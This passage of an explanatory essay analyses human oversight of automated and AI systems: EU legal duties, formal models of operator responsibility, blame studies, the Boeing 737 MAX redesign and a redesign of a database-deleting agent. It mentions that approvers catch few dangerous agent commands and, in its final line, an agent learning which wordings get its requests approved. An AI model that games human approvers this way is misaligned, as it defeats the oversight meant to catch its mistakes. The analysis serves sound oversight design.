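| Duty | Who must act | What it gives, and to whom | When it applies | What an assessor should check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22(1): no solely automated decision with significant effects, unless an exception applies | The company that makes the decision, possibly including one that supplies a score | Protection for the affected person | Now, before the decision | Whether the human's answer depends on anything besides the score |
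| GDPR Article 22(3): human intervention | The company that makes the decision | Review for the affected person, who can also give her view and contest the result | Now, usually after the decision | Whether the reviewer can change the result and has all the data |
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h): explanation | The company that makes the decision | An explanation for the affected person | Now, on request | Whether a customer can find a mistake with its help |
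| AI Act Article 14(1)–(4): effective oversight | The provider | The means for the operator to understand, override and stop the system | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, for regulated products | Whether operators can do these things in a realistic trial |
| AI Act Article 14(5): two confirmations of a remote biometric match | The provider designs for it and the deployer applies it | A joint approval right for two people | December 2, 2027, before anyone acts on the match | Whether each person checks the match separately |
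| AI Act Article 26(2): suitable people | The deployer | Authority, training and support for the operator | Same dates as Article 14(1)–(4) | Workload, and what happens to operators who overrule the system |

An arrangement can meet one requirement and fail another. For example, a lender may have an excellent complaints department and still break Article 22(1) of the GDPR, because correcting automatic refusals after a complaint doesn't make them lawful if none of the exceptions covers them.

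### Do these rules protect people or just the systems?

Ben Green's 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* argues that such rules may do harm. It surveys 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and finds two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't perform the oversight these policies expect of them. The second flaw follows from the first, because officials who assume that a human will catch the mistakes may adopt a faulty or controversial system they would otherwise have rejected. The vendor and the agency can then blame the human when something goes wrong.

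In the United States, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges could consider a secret commercial algorithm's prediction of whether a defendant would reoffend, provided the score didn't determine the sentence. The court also required written warnings about the tool's limitations. The judge's discretion helped make the tool acceptable, but a judge who can't examine how it works may have trouble knowing when to disregard it.

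Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it and to show evidence that any human oversight they propose works. The public would then review the justification democratically. This would move the burden from the operator, who has to catch each mistake, to the institution that wants to use the system.

The AI Act doesn't rely on human oversight alone. It also has requirements for risk management, data quality, accuracy and robustness, and Article 14 describes oversight as dealing in particular with risks that remain despite them. This is a good answer to the charge that the Act treats a human as a substitute for a sound system. But a provider or regulator under pressure might still accept a weaker system because somebody is watching it.

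A second reply is that bad oversight doesn't prove that good oversight is impossible. Sterz and colleagues set out conditions for an effective overseer, including causal power and sufficient knowledge. They used these to examine Article 14 and discussed how design, training and working conditions could help people meet them. Regulators could test for these conditions, but the account doesn't show that most organizations will meet them. The experiments with pilots and AI agents suggest that many won't if their operators have to approve a long series of routine actions.

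The third reply is that someone who reviews one contested loan has more reason to look closely than someone who clicks through 200 recommendations, and that the applicant can supply facts the software didn't have. Green's evidence about routine oversight therefore seems less damaging to the right to human review under Article 22. But only people who contest a decision benefit from this kind of review.

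An example shows why the objection still matters. Suppose the lender's software wrongly recommends refusing 40 of every 1,000 applicants, and an officer catches one mistake in eight, which is close to the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands. She saves five applicants, and the other 35 lose their loans. If the lender instead halved the software's error rate, only 20 would lose their loans, even without an officer.

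Green's objection is strongest against regulators who treat the presence of a human as proof of safety, but it is a much weaker reason to abolish review, because without it the 40 applicants would have nobody to correct even the obvious mistakes. Article 14 already requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, and regulators could interpret this as requiring evidence. They could ask the provider what share of planted errors its operators caught in a realistic trial, and refuse to count the operators as a safeguard if it was one in eight.

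## Judging how much of an outcome the operator answers for

Researchers have proposed two main ways to calculate an operator's share of responsibility for a harm that she and a machine could each have prevented. One measures how much she influences the system's decisions, and the other measures her power to prevent the harm. The two methods can give very different numbers for the same operator.

### The operator's influence on decisions

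Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure how much of the variation in a system's actions comes from the human and not from the automation:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

- Z is the action the system finally carries out.
- Y is everything the automation contributes, such as its measurements, analysis and recommendation.
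- H(Z) is the entropy of Z, the average uncertainty about which action it will be. If the possible actions have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, H(Z) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. Two equally likely actions give an entropy of one bit, and an action that is certain gives zero.
- H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about Z that remains for someone who already knows Y.

An operator who always does what the machine recommends scores 0, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict the action. An operator whose choices are unrelated to the machine's output scores 1, or 100 percent.

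Suppose a factory inspector accepts or rejects items, of which 40 percent are defective. Defective items tend to be longer, but some good ones are long too. Judging by length alone, she would be right about 69 percent of the time. A machine that measures something else is right about 87 percent of the time, and it shows her a red light for "defective" or a green one for "good". She has the final word on every item. If she combines the light with her own impression in the best possible way, 1,000 items turn out roughly like this:

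| Light | Items | She rejects | She accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 425 | 417 | 8 |
| Green | 575 | 8 | 567 |

The uncertainty about her decision is about 0.98 bits for someone who can't see the light and about 0.12 bits for someone who can. Her score is therefore 0.12 / 0.98, or about 12 percent. She has full formal authority, but a sensible inspector would overrule the machine only about 16 times in 1,000 because it discriminates so much better than she does. If the machine were no better than she is, she would score 69 percent.

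The 12 percent describes her average influence over many items, so it isn't her share of the blame for a particular one. If a defective item passes on a green light, she could still have rejected it. A high score isn't necessarily good, because an inspector who ignored the light and tossed a coin would score 100 percent.

The model also assumes that the operator, the machine and their environment don't change over time, which rules out learning and fatigue. It assumes that the assessor knows the relevant probabilities or can estimate them from a long record. The calculation for the inspector also assumes that she is perfectly rational, knows how accurate the machine is, and has information independent of the machine's.

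The score leaves out time, which is its most serious omission for anyone comparing approval with veto. Douer and Meyer point out that the two arrangements can get the same score, because the same information flows through both and they differ only in whether agreement requires an action. An operator with two seconds to veto therefore scores the same as one with two hours, although only the second has time to think.

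### Computed, measured and self-rated responsibility

To see whether people behave as the model predicts, Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, had 60 students play the inspector. The items were rectangles on a screen. For half the students, the lengths of good and defective items overlapped a lot, which made these students less accurate. Everyone worked with both a less accurate machine and an accurate one. The researchers applied the formula to the students' actual choices and asked them to rate their own contribution from 1 to 7:

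| Student | Machine | Computed | Measured | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The four combinations came out in the same order on all three measures. The students judged their influence more accurately than one might expect from the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, where people with several useless options felt more responsible than people with one. This may be because the students learned after every item whether they had been right.

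The model was far off in the second row. Less accurate students overestimated their own ability and overruled the accurate machine too often. They would have done better by always obeying the light, so their extra influence made the decisions worse.

A second experiment, with 30 less accurate students, produced a similar gap (12 percent computed, 43 percent measured). It also included a machine that discriminated just as well but had a much more cautious threshold, so it flagged about 80 percent of items, roughly half of which were fine. With this machine, the computed share rose to 73 percent and the measured share to 85 percent, because the students had good reason to question a red light. An operator's influence therefore depends on both the machine's accuracy and whether its settings match her priorities.

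Across all six conditions, the correlation between computed and measured responsibility was 0.98, but a correlation can be this high even when one of the predictions is wrong by 34 percentage points.

### Judging a single event

An investigator usually has one accident to explain and no use for an average. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, therefore add two measures for a single event. The first compares what the operator should have believed, given everything she knew, with what she would have believed from the machine's information alone and from her own alone. The closer her belief is to the machine-only version, the smaller her share. The second measures how reasonable her action was:

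Reasonableness = e<sup>U(chosen action)</sup> / e<sup>U(best action)</sup>

U is the benefit the operator could expect from an action, given what she knew at the time. The best action scores 1 and worse ones score less.

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies these ideas to a cheese factory in Israel. An operator there receives an alert that a milk tank is empty and presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and reports a tank as empty when it still contains milk. Flushing such a tank costs 5,040 shekels on average. Climbing up to check an empty tank delays production by 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels.

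Alerts are right 99.975 percent of the time. Even when the operator suspects a mistake, the tank is empty about 99.8 percent of the time, so flushing has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, compared with about 748 for checking. The best policy is to obey every alert, which gives the operator a computed responsibility of zero.

Checking the tank would therefore be less reasonable than flushing it, but how much less depends on the units used for costs. The formula gives checking a score of practically zero when costs are in shekels and about 48 percent when they are in thousands of shekels. An investigator who uses this measure has to choose a scale and justify it before looking at the result.

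Five employees judged an operator who had obeyed a false alert and ruined a tank that the shift supervisor had filled half an hour earlier. The control room operator among them thought the operator in the scenario bore little responsibility, while the shift supervisor and two senior managers held him fully responsible. In another scenario, the operator checked a suspicious alert before acting and found that it was right. Three of the five held him responsible for the delay, so an operator could be blamed either for obeying an alert or for checking it.

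Five opinions are only an anecdote, as Douer and colleagues acknowledge. The supervisor also had a point, because the operator could have called the person who had just filled the tank, an option the calculation leaves out. The calculation also treats all alerts alike, although a full tank lasts about four hours, so an alert after 30 minutes is much more suspicious than usual. A computed responsibility of zero shows that obeying alerts is a good policy, but it doesn't settle whether the operator should have obeyed this one.

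### Dividing up the power to prevent a harm

Baier and colleagues start from what each agent could have prevented, which they judge either in advance or in hindsight. In advance, they look at the whole tree of choices and find the smallest groups of agents that could guarantee from the start that the harm won't happen. In hindsight, they follow the path that events took and identify who could still have guaranteed at some point that the harm wouldn't happen, given what those agents knew then.

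A person's share of responsibility can differ depending on whether it is judged in advance or in hindsight. Suppose three victims of a car accident need first aid, and four bystanders arrive one after another, each able to save one victim. In advance, any three of the bystanders could save everyone, so each of the four has a quarter of the responsibility. If the first and third help, the second and fourth don't, and one victim dies, then in hindsight the fourth has all of the responsibility, because only she knew that her help would decide whether everyone lived.

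The shares come from the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint result among the members of a group. Imagine the agents joining a group one by one. In each possible order, one agent's arrival first gives the group the power to prevent the harm. An agent's share is the fraction of orders in which it is the one that does so:

Share of *i* = (1 / *n*!) × Σ [*g*(earlier agents and *i*) − *g*(earlier agents)]

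The sum covers all *n*! possible orders of the *n* agents. The function *g* is 1 if the group can prevent the harm and 0 if it can't.

Suppose a machine can refrain from proposing a harmful action and an approver can refuse it. Either can prevent the harm alone, so if they join a group one at a time, the first to join gives the group the power to prevent it. Each comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each gets half of the responsibility. If the company adds a second approver and requires both approvers to agree, there are six possible orders. Each of the three agents comes first in two of them and gets one third.

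The result is different if either approver's agreement is enough, because blocking the outcome then takes both refusals. An approver supplies the power to block only when she joins after the other approver and before the machine, which happens in one of the six possible orders.

| Arrangement | Machine | First approver | Second approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 1/2 | 1/2 | None |
| Two approvers, both must agree | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
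| Two approvers, either can agree | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

When a second approver must also agree, the first can still prevent the harm alone. Her share of responsibility falls only because the shares add up to one and are now divided among more agents, so a smaller share doesn't mean she is less to blame. Baier and colleagues warn that the shares are meant for comparing agents within one model, not for comparing different models. A company that quoted them could make everyone look less responsible just by adding approvers.

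An older measure by Chockler and Halpern, which Baier and colleagues translate into their own framework, avoids this problem. It divides one by the size of the smallest group that includes the agent and can prevent the harm. The first approver scores 1 in the first two arrangements and 1/2 in the third, which better describes how her power changes.

Under the game-theoretic account, the factory inspector's share is 100 percent if a defective item reaches a customer, because she could have rejected it and the light can't accept or reject anything. This is higher than the 12 percent because it measures her power to stop the item rather than how much she usually adds to the machine's judgment. Neither number measures fault, since following a machine that is right more often than she is may have been the best thing to do.

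### Whom people blame

People who hear about an accident react without calculating shares of responsibility, and their reactions can influence juries and managers. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and six colleagues (2020) asked people to judge imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. In some of the cars, a human drove and a machine could override her, while in others the roles were reversed.

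The first study had 786 participants. In one scenario, the main driver failed to swerve and the backup driver failed to step in. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, an earlier version of the paper, give the average ratings on a 100-point scale that combines blame and causal responsibility:

| Main driver | Backup driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of backup driver |
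|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

The machine got less blame when it shared control with a human than when machines had both roles, even though it made the same mistake. People weren't more lenient toward machines in general, since a machine backup driver scored 84 and a human one 87 when the backup driver made the only mistake by swerving into the pedestrian.

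The size of the effect varied a lot across studies. When both drivers made a mistake, the human's rating was about 17 points higher than the machine's in each of the first two studies and 11 points higher in the fourth. The difference was less than four points in the third and fifth studies, and the fifth was the largest, with 2,000 participants. The direction of the effect seems fairly reliable, but the human does not always get much more blame.

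A human who could only override the machine got slightly less blame than one who drove (73 compared with 78). This is a rough guide to how people see someone with a veto, but nobody in these scenarios had to approve an action in advance. To compare approvers with veto holders, researchers could describe the same accident twice, once with an operator who clicked "accept" and once with one who let the veto countdown run out.

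An operator who approves a harmful action might well get more blame than one who fails to veto it. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research in which people blamed harmful actions more than failures to act. If that applies here, a company could make its operators look less guilty by switching from approval to veto, even if the operators could prevent the same harms under both.

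### Do operators absorb blame for the machine?

Madeleine Elish argues that operators can take the blame for systems they barely control. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Here the human takes the damage, which protects the technology and its makers. Douer and Meyer use the term for people whom designers keep in the loop for emergencies they may be unable to handle.

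The claim is that the operator had little control and that she got more blame than her control justified. Evidence that blame stays high as an operator's control falls would support it, while evidence that blame shifts to the manufacturer or employer would count against it.

Beckers and colleagues asked 250 people to assign blame in scenarios where a car had been driving itself for a long time and suddenly asked the driver to take over. The driver failed and the car crashed. Some drivers had been paying full attention, while others had been looking for a podcast, reading the news or daydreaming. Participants recognized that the distracted drivers were less aware of the situation and less able to take over, but blamed them about ten points more than the attentive ones. Perceived ability had no detectable effect on blame. Participants blamed the car and its manufacturer more than 50 points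 less than the driver.

Some of this blame is reasonable. A driver who chooses to read the news reduces her own ability to respond, much like van Inwagen's ambulance driver. Blaming a driver equally when her mind wanders during a long, monotonous drive is harder to justify, yet participants made no significant distinction between the two. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2014 ethical analysis, argues that punishing drivers for inattention is legitimate only if we can expect them to foresee the danger and prevent it. If drivers typically can't, convicting them would officially label them wrongdoers when they are not.

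Other results count against a broad version of Elish's claim. According to Beckers and colleagues, earlier studies found that people shift blame to the car or its manufacturer when the driver has no steering wheel, pedals or other way to intervene. People therefore seem to notice when controls are missing, but not when a driver has controls she can't use in time. An operator might still be blamed if she had a stop button, even if pressing it would have been too late to help.

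*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, whether or not the situation was difficult. This is good evidence against a general prejudice in favor of machines, but weaker evidence against Elish, whose argument is about humans and machines that share control.

Operators have drawn the blame in some real cases but not in others. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, a county prosecutor cleared the company of criminal charges, and press coverage focused on the distracted backup driver, as Awad and Levine report. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the Patriot officer who hadn't aborted the missile that hit the F/A-18. But investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and the SEC brought its case against Knight Capital, not its technicians,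 over the runaway trades.

Famous accidents can be chosen to support either side, so a fairer test would take every accident of one kind over several years and ask assessors who don't know the penalties to judge what each operator could have prevented. Researchers could then check who lost a job, paid damages or faced charges. Elish would be right about that industry if operators with almost no control suffered as much as those with plenty, and wrong if the consequences shifted to employers and manufacturers as the operators' control fell.

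## Redesigning who holds which authority

If an operator keeps taking the blame for harms she couldn't prevent, someone has to change who holds which authority, because measuring blame better won't help her much. A designer can work out what to change from the same trees an assessor uses to judge an operator.

### When someone can force either answer

Naumov and Tao proved a theorem in 2025 about procedures that end in yes or no and in which everyone knows what has happened so far. Such a procedure has no gap in counterfactual responsibility exactly when, on every path through the procedure, one person can at some point force either answer. They call this person a dictator, although the power may last for only one decision and may belong to different people on different paths.

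Half of the proof is easy. If Ann can force either answer, then whatever the answer is, she could have forced the other one.

For the other half, suppose a procedure has no gaps but has a path on which nobody can ever force whichever answer they choose. Someone is responsible for the result at the end of that path, so at some point on it someone could force a yes or a no. At the earliest such point, suppose Ann can force a yes but not a no. If she plays for yes, the others can respond in a way that never gives her the power to force a no. Nobody else can force a no while she can force a yes. The procedure can therefore end in a yes that nobody could have prevented at any point, which contradicts the assumption that there are no gaps.

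The main example is the launch of American Minuteman II nuclear missiles. The President must give the order, and two officers must then turn their keys at the same moment. The keys are 12 feet apart so that one person can't turn both.

| What happens | Counterfactually responsible |
|---|---|
| The President gives no order | Nobody |
| The President gives the order, but at least one officer doesn't turn the key | Nobody |
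| The President gives the order and both officers turn their keys | All three |

The President and the two officers could each have prevented a launch, but none of them could have guaranteed one, because the President depends on the officers and each officer depends on the other. If the United States came under attack and the President ordered no retaliation, no single person would be counterfactually responsible for the missiles not being launched, although the President would have seen to it that they were not.

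Whether this gap is a defect depends on which outcome would be harmful. Someone who mainly fears a mistaken launch should be satisfied with the procedure, because any one of three people can stop it. A designer should therefore decide which outcome would be harmful before trying to close any gaps.

An approver can decide whether a proposed action happens, but can't make an unproposed one happen. This doesn't matter when the harm is the deletion of a needed database, because without a proposal the database stays. It did matter when the software never proposed copying the files from a server that was about to be retired. If the operator can start a copy herself, she can decide whether the files are copied even when the software proposes nothing.

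Giving her the right to start every kind of action would be a mistake. If she could start deletions too, she could destroy the database alone, even when the software would not have deleted anything. A right to start actions is most useful where failing to act does harm.

The theorem fails if there are three possible results. Suppose the software offers the operator two of the options "delete", "archive" and "keep", and she picks one. She is counterfactually responsible for the result because she could have picked the other option, but at no point can anyone force whichever of the three results they want. The theorem also becomes weaker when people lack information. Having someone on every path who at some point *knows how* to force either answer is then sufficient, but not always necessary.

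### Two people who must both agree

Suppose two employees, Mara and Tom, must both agree before the company deletes a database, much as two people must confirm a remote biometric match under the AI Act. If they answer at the same moment, they are in the same position as the missile officers. If Tom answers after seeing Mara's decision, one row changes:

| Answers | Responsible if they answer at once | Responsible if Mara goes first |
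|---|---|---|
| Both agree | Mara and Tom | Mara and Tom |
| Mara agrees, Tom refuses | Nobody | Tom |
| Mara refuses | Nobody | Nobody |

The table covers only counterfactual responsibility. Once Mara has agreed, Tom can force either answer, so he is responsible if he refuses. If Mara refuses first, she sees to it that the database stays, as the Board does when it denies Beach's petition.

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, explain that taking turns can reduce responsibility gaps because later agents have more information, which may let them prevent a harm they otherwise couldn't. Similarly, a "give way" sign puts two drivers in order, so that after a crash it is clear which of them should have waited.

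But Tom may copy Mara's answer. The company could prevent this by hiding her answer and asking him even when she has refused. The two checks would then be independent, but Tom wouldn't know how to guarantee approval, so nobody would be responsible for a refusal.

Hiding the answer seems better for deletions, because wrongly approving one does far more harm than wrongly refusing one. For copying files from a retiring server, where refusal does the harm, the company should let either employee approve the copy alone, so that each can make sure it happens.

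### Gaps and shared responsibility

Closing a gap can create diffusion of responsibility, which means that several agents are responsible for the same outcome. Jiang and Naumov illustrate this with a salsa competition. Ann, Bob and Charles each choose a red, white or blue costume, and their team is disqualified unless a woman and a man wear the same color. The order in which they choose determines who could have prevented a disqualification:

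| Order | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| All at once | Nobody |
| Ann, Bob, Charles | Bob and Charles |
| Bob, Ann, Charles | Ann and Charles |
| Bob, Charles, Ann | Ann |

In the last order, Ann can match either man, but neither man can be sure of a match when he chooses, so only Ann is responsible. Such an order doesn't always exist. If two people can each prevent a harm when everyone acts at once, each can still prevent it when people take turns, so no order will remove their shared responsibility.

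Jiang and Naumov generally regard diffusion of responsibility as undesirable because it can lead to a "circle of blame", or to bystanders who each leave the problem to someone else. But in their paper on diffusion, Naumov and Tao prove that if two agents take turns with full information and never share responsibility, one of them must be able to force any result from the start. Under those conditions, an operator and a machine can avoid sharing responsibility only if one of them has complete control, which is a serious drawback.

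If an operator must approve deletions, the software and the operator share responsibility by design. That seems an acceptable drawback, because the operator is there to provide a second chance to prevent the harm.

Mohsen and Naumov take this view too. They say a procedure has *k-oversight* if at least *k* agents are responsible for every harmful outcome, and they treat the overlap as a safety net. With two-oversight, for example, one rogue agent can't cause the harm unless another agent also fails to prevent it.

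They also give a fast method for finding out how much oversight a process allows. It works backwards from the harm:

1. Give level 0 to every point from which the harm is certain.
2. Give level 1 to every remaining point where one choice can lead to level 0, and to any point that leads only to points with a level.
3. Continue in the same way with levels 2, 3 and so on.

The level of the starting point is roughly the smallest number of avoidable mistakes that lead to the harm. It is also the largest *k* for which some division of control achieves *k*-oversight. The designer can reach this maximum with only *k* agents by giving one agent all the choices at level 1, another all the choices at level 2, and so on.

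For the loss of the sales database under approval, the operator's decision is at level 1 and the software's is at level 2. It takes two mistakes to lose the database, so two agents can each prevent the loss. Under abort, some records are certain to be lost as soon as the deletion starts. If the harm is the loss of *any* record, the operator's decision is at level 0 and the software's is at level 1. Hiring more people to watch the stop button would not add a second safeguard against this harm. To add one, the company has to change the process, for example by adding a delay.

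### Checking a large system

The level method is fast relative to the number of points in a diagram, and it works even if the diagram contains loops. For systems too large to draw, checking for gaps is much harder because it is Π₃-complete. Jiang and Naumov also prove that checking for diffusion is only Π₂-complete.

The number in a class's name roughly counts how often the question switches between "every" and "some". To rule out gaps, a checker must ask whether, for *every* harmful course of events, *some* agent had a different move that would have prevented the harm under *every* later response. Oddly, checking that a system has neither gaps nor diffusion is only Π₂-complete, which puts it in a lower class than checking for gaps alone.

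These results describe the worst case, and many real systems may be easier to check. But a company shouldn't expect software to certify every large network of agents quickly. It can check one serious harm at a time, or make sure that some named person gets the final say on every path, in which case the gap-free theorem makes the search unnecessary.

### Who answers for a gap

A gap may itself be somebody's responsibility. In December 2014, while Barry Beach was seeking clemency, a Montana legislator introduced a bill that would let the Governor grant it whatever the Board decided. The Board had already made clear that it would deny the petition, and the Governor supported it. Shi models the situation like this:

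```
Legislature
├─ rejects the bill → Board
│                     ├─ denies → Beach stays in prison
│                     └─ recommends → Governor
│                                     ├─ refuses → Beach stays in prison
│                                     └─ grants → Beach goes free
└─ passes the bill → Governor
                     ├─ refuses → Beach stays in prison
                     └─ grants → Beach goes free
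```

Suppose the Legislature rejects the bill and the Board denies the petition. Nobody is counterfactually responsible for Beach's staying in prison, because nobody acting alone could have guaranteed his release. The Board also doesn't see to it that he stays in prison, because it couldn't have guaranteed that result at the start, when the Legislature could still pass the bill.

But the Legislature could have prevented the responsibility gap. If it had passed the bill, the Governor would have been responsible for whatever happened next. The Legislature is therefore counterfactually responsible for nobody being responsible, and so is the Board, which could have passed the decision to the Governor. Shi calls this higher-order responsibility. In reality, the Montana House approved the bill in January 2015, and the Governor granted clemency that November.

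The case of the lost server files fits the same tree if a manager first decides whether the operator may start copies herself. The manager replaces the Legislature, the software replaces the Board, and the operator replaces the Governor. If the manager withholds the right and the software proposes nothing, nobody is responsible for the loss in either sense. The manager is responsible for this gap because she could have given the operator the right. The software could also have prevented the gap, but if software can't deserve blame, only the manager is accountable for it.

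Shi applies the idea to managers who assign tasks and to governing bodies that set the rules. Jiang and Naumov give the example of a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the chair assigned it to a reviewer, the reviewer is responsible. If the chair assigned it to nobody, the chair is responsible for the lack of a responsible reviewer. If the chair fell ill and nobody named a replacement, there is a gap at this level too, and one can ask who should have named the replacement.

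Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* agents each act once, in turn, and the harm was avoidable, someone is responsible at one of the first *n* levels.

A manager could abuse this idea by closing gaps only on paper, for example by giving the operator the right to start copies without telling the operator which servers are about to be retired. The tree would then show that the operator is responsible and the manager is not. An assessor should therefore count a gap as closed only if the person who received the new power also has the knowledge and time to use it.

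### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's redesign of MCAS, a flight-control function on the 737 MAX, shows how much a designer can improve a system without giving the operator any new right. According to the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, in some unusual maneuvers the aircraft's larger engines made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the adjustable surface on the tail, to push the nose down. It activated when a sensor reported a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air.

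The pilots didn't approve these movements. They could override MCAS with electric trim switches on the control wheel, or disable it with two cutout switches between the seats. Both of these abort rights had a weakness. Releasing a trim switch reset MCAS, so if the sensor still gave a false reading, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. The cutout switches disabled the motor for good but left the stabilizer wherever it was.

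Each command moved the stabilizer by a set amount, whatever its position at the time. After several commands, the pilots could no longer compensate by pulling on the control column alone.

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX with a miscalibrated sensor crashed after takeoff from Jakarta, killing 189 people. On the aircraft's previous flight, another crew had encountered the same fault, used the cutout switches and landed safely. The FAA concluded that an average crew could work out the problem. Its November 7 emergency directive required crews to follow a revised procedure but did not change MCAS. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people.

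The FAA found that both crews were unable to manage the moving stabilizer and the many other cockpit effects of the sensor failure. A simple tree still makes the pilots look responsible, because on one branch they use the cutout switches and land safely. Another crew's success showed that using the switches could work, but it didn't show that a crew could rely on finding that solution in time.

The FAA approved these changes in November 2020:

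| | Before the crashes | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One faulty sensor could activate MCAS | MCAS compares two sensors and ignores readings that differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Repetition | MCAS could act again and again on the same false reading | It acts once, until the angle of attack has fallen again |
| Authority | Commands could add up beyond what the control column could correct | MCAS stops while the column still gives the pilots enough control |
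| Other faulty trim commands | One rare computer fault required pilots to react in time | The flight computers monitor each other and shut down faulty commands |
| Warning that the sensors disagree | It worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display | Standard on every aircraft |
| Pilots' means of stopping MCAS | Trim switches and cutout switches | The same switches |

Boeing also revised or added eight emergency procedures, and pilots received new training. But the FAA no longer relied on training alone. It required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

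The last row of the table is the most instructive because the limit on authority moved the point of no return without changing the pilots' abort rights. Pilots can now control the aircraft in the ordinary way after one false activation, so they have time to find out what is wrong. If both sensors gave the same wrong reading, the comparison wouldn't detect it, but the limits on repetition and authority would still apply.

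A redesign needs to be tested on the actual machine. Before returning a 737 MAX to service, an airline had to test the aircraft's sensors and make a readiness flight, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*.

### Redesigning the database arrangement

Suppose the storage company lets deletions run unless an operator aborts them, and requires approval for copies. It can redesign both arrangements by listing the harms, working out who can prevent each one, making changes, and then reassessing who can prevent each harm.

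The company names four harms:

1. A database that somebody needs loses some of its records.
2. A database that somebody needs loses at least half of its records.
3. An unused database stays and costs money.
4. The company retires a server before anyone has copied its files.

Only the software can prevent the first harm. Either the software or the operator can prevent the second, but the operator can do so only if nothing distracts her. Neither can prevent the third or fourth alone, because the software has to start the preventive action and the operator has to let it go ahead.

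The company then considers what it could change:

- **Delay and reversibility.** A deletion first hides the database for 48 hours, during which the operator can restore it. This must apply to every route by which the agent can delete data. Someone also restores a backup as a test.
- **Default.** If anyone has opened the database in the past year, it stays unless people agree to delete it.
- **Order.** The team that owns such a database answers before the operator, because it knows whether it needs the data. The operator checks something else, such as whether the backup works, so she has less reason to copy the team's answer.
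- **Starting right.** The operator can start a copy herself and sees a list of servers that are about to retire.

If ten of the 200 daily deletions involve recently opened databases, the operator spends about eight minutes a day on them instead of nearly three hours on all 200. The second round looks like this:

| Harm | Who could prevent it before | Who can prevent it now |
|---|---|---|
| Some needed records lost | The software | The software and the operator, plus the owners of recently opened databases |
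| Half of the needed records lost | The software, and the operator if nothing distracts her | The same agents as in the row above |
| An unused database stays | Nobody alone | Nobody alone |
| Server files lost | Nobody alone | The operator |

The company leaves the third gap open because an unused database costs only a few dollars to keep, and saving that money would hardly justify weakening the protection against mistaken deletions.

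The delay also helps when the access logs omit the sales team's visits to a database. Under the new default, the software could still hide the database, but the salespeople would probably complain in time for the operator to restore it.

Checking again also reveals a new harm, because the sales team can't work while its database is hidden. Only the software can prevent this, since it hides the database without asking. The company could accept an occasional lost hour or announce each deletion a day ahead.

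Finally, the company has to test whether the operator has the knowledge and time to prevent the loss, as well as the rights. It can hide a dummy database without warning and see whether she restores it. If she regularly fails, the company shouldn't list her among the people who can prevent the loss, whatever the tree shows.

### What the models leave out

The trees don't show what duties each person had. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that what people answer for after a harm depends on the obligations they had beforehand. If the operator can start a copy but nobody has told her that copying is her job, she is counterfactually responsible for lost files without having neglected any duty. The company should therefore make copying her job when it gives her the right to start a copy.

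The trees also ignore how likely each event is, so even a tiny chance of failure can defeat a guarantee. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes responsibility in systems where outcomes depend partly on chance. It also calculates how agents would act if they weighed their rewards against their share of responsibility. That calculation is relevant to a redesign because an operator who learns she will answer for every wrong deletion may start refusing all deletions.

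Feedback loops are harder to deal with. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, set four conditions for dividing responsibility among individual people and AI agents:

- Nobody answers for an outcome they didn't help cause.
- Nobody's share exceeds what they could foresee.
- Every type of outcome has at least one agent with a substantial share.
- The shares add up to the whole.

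They prove that in their model, no division can meet all four conditions once the AI agents are autonomous enough and people and agents influence each other in a loop. More oversight doesn't help if the agents stay just as autonomous.

The result depends heavily on the last condition. If nobody can foresee much of what a group will do, the foreseeable shares unsurprisingly fail to add up to the whole. One could accept that part of a harm is no individual's fault, or hold several parties jointly liable, as courts sometimes do. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest shared forms of accountability.

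A designer can also try to stop the agent from learning which wording gets requests accepted, for example by having the storage system write the requests.
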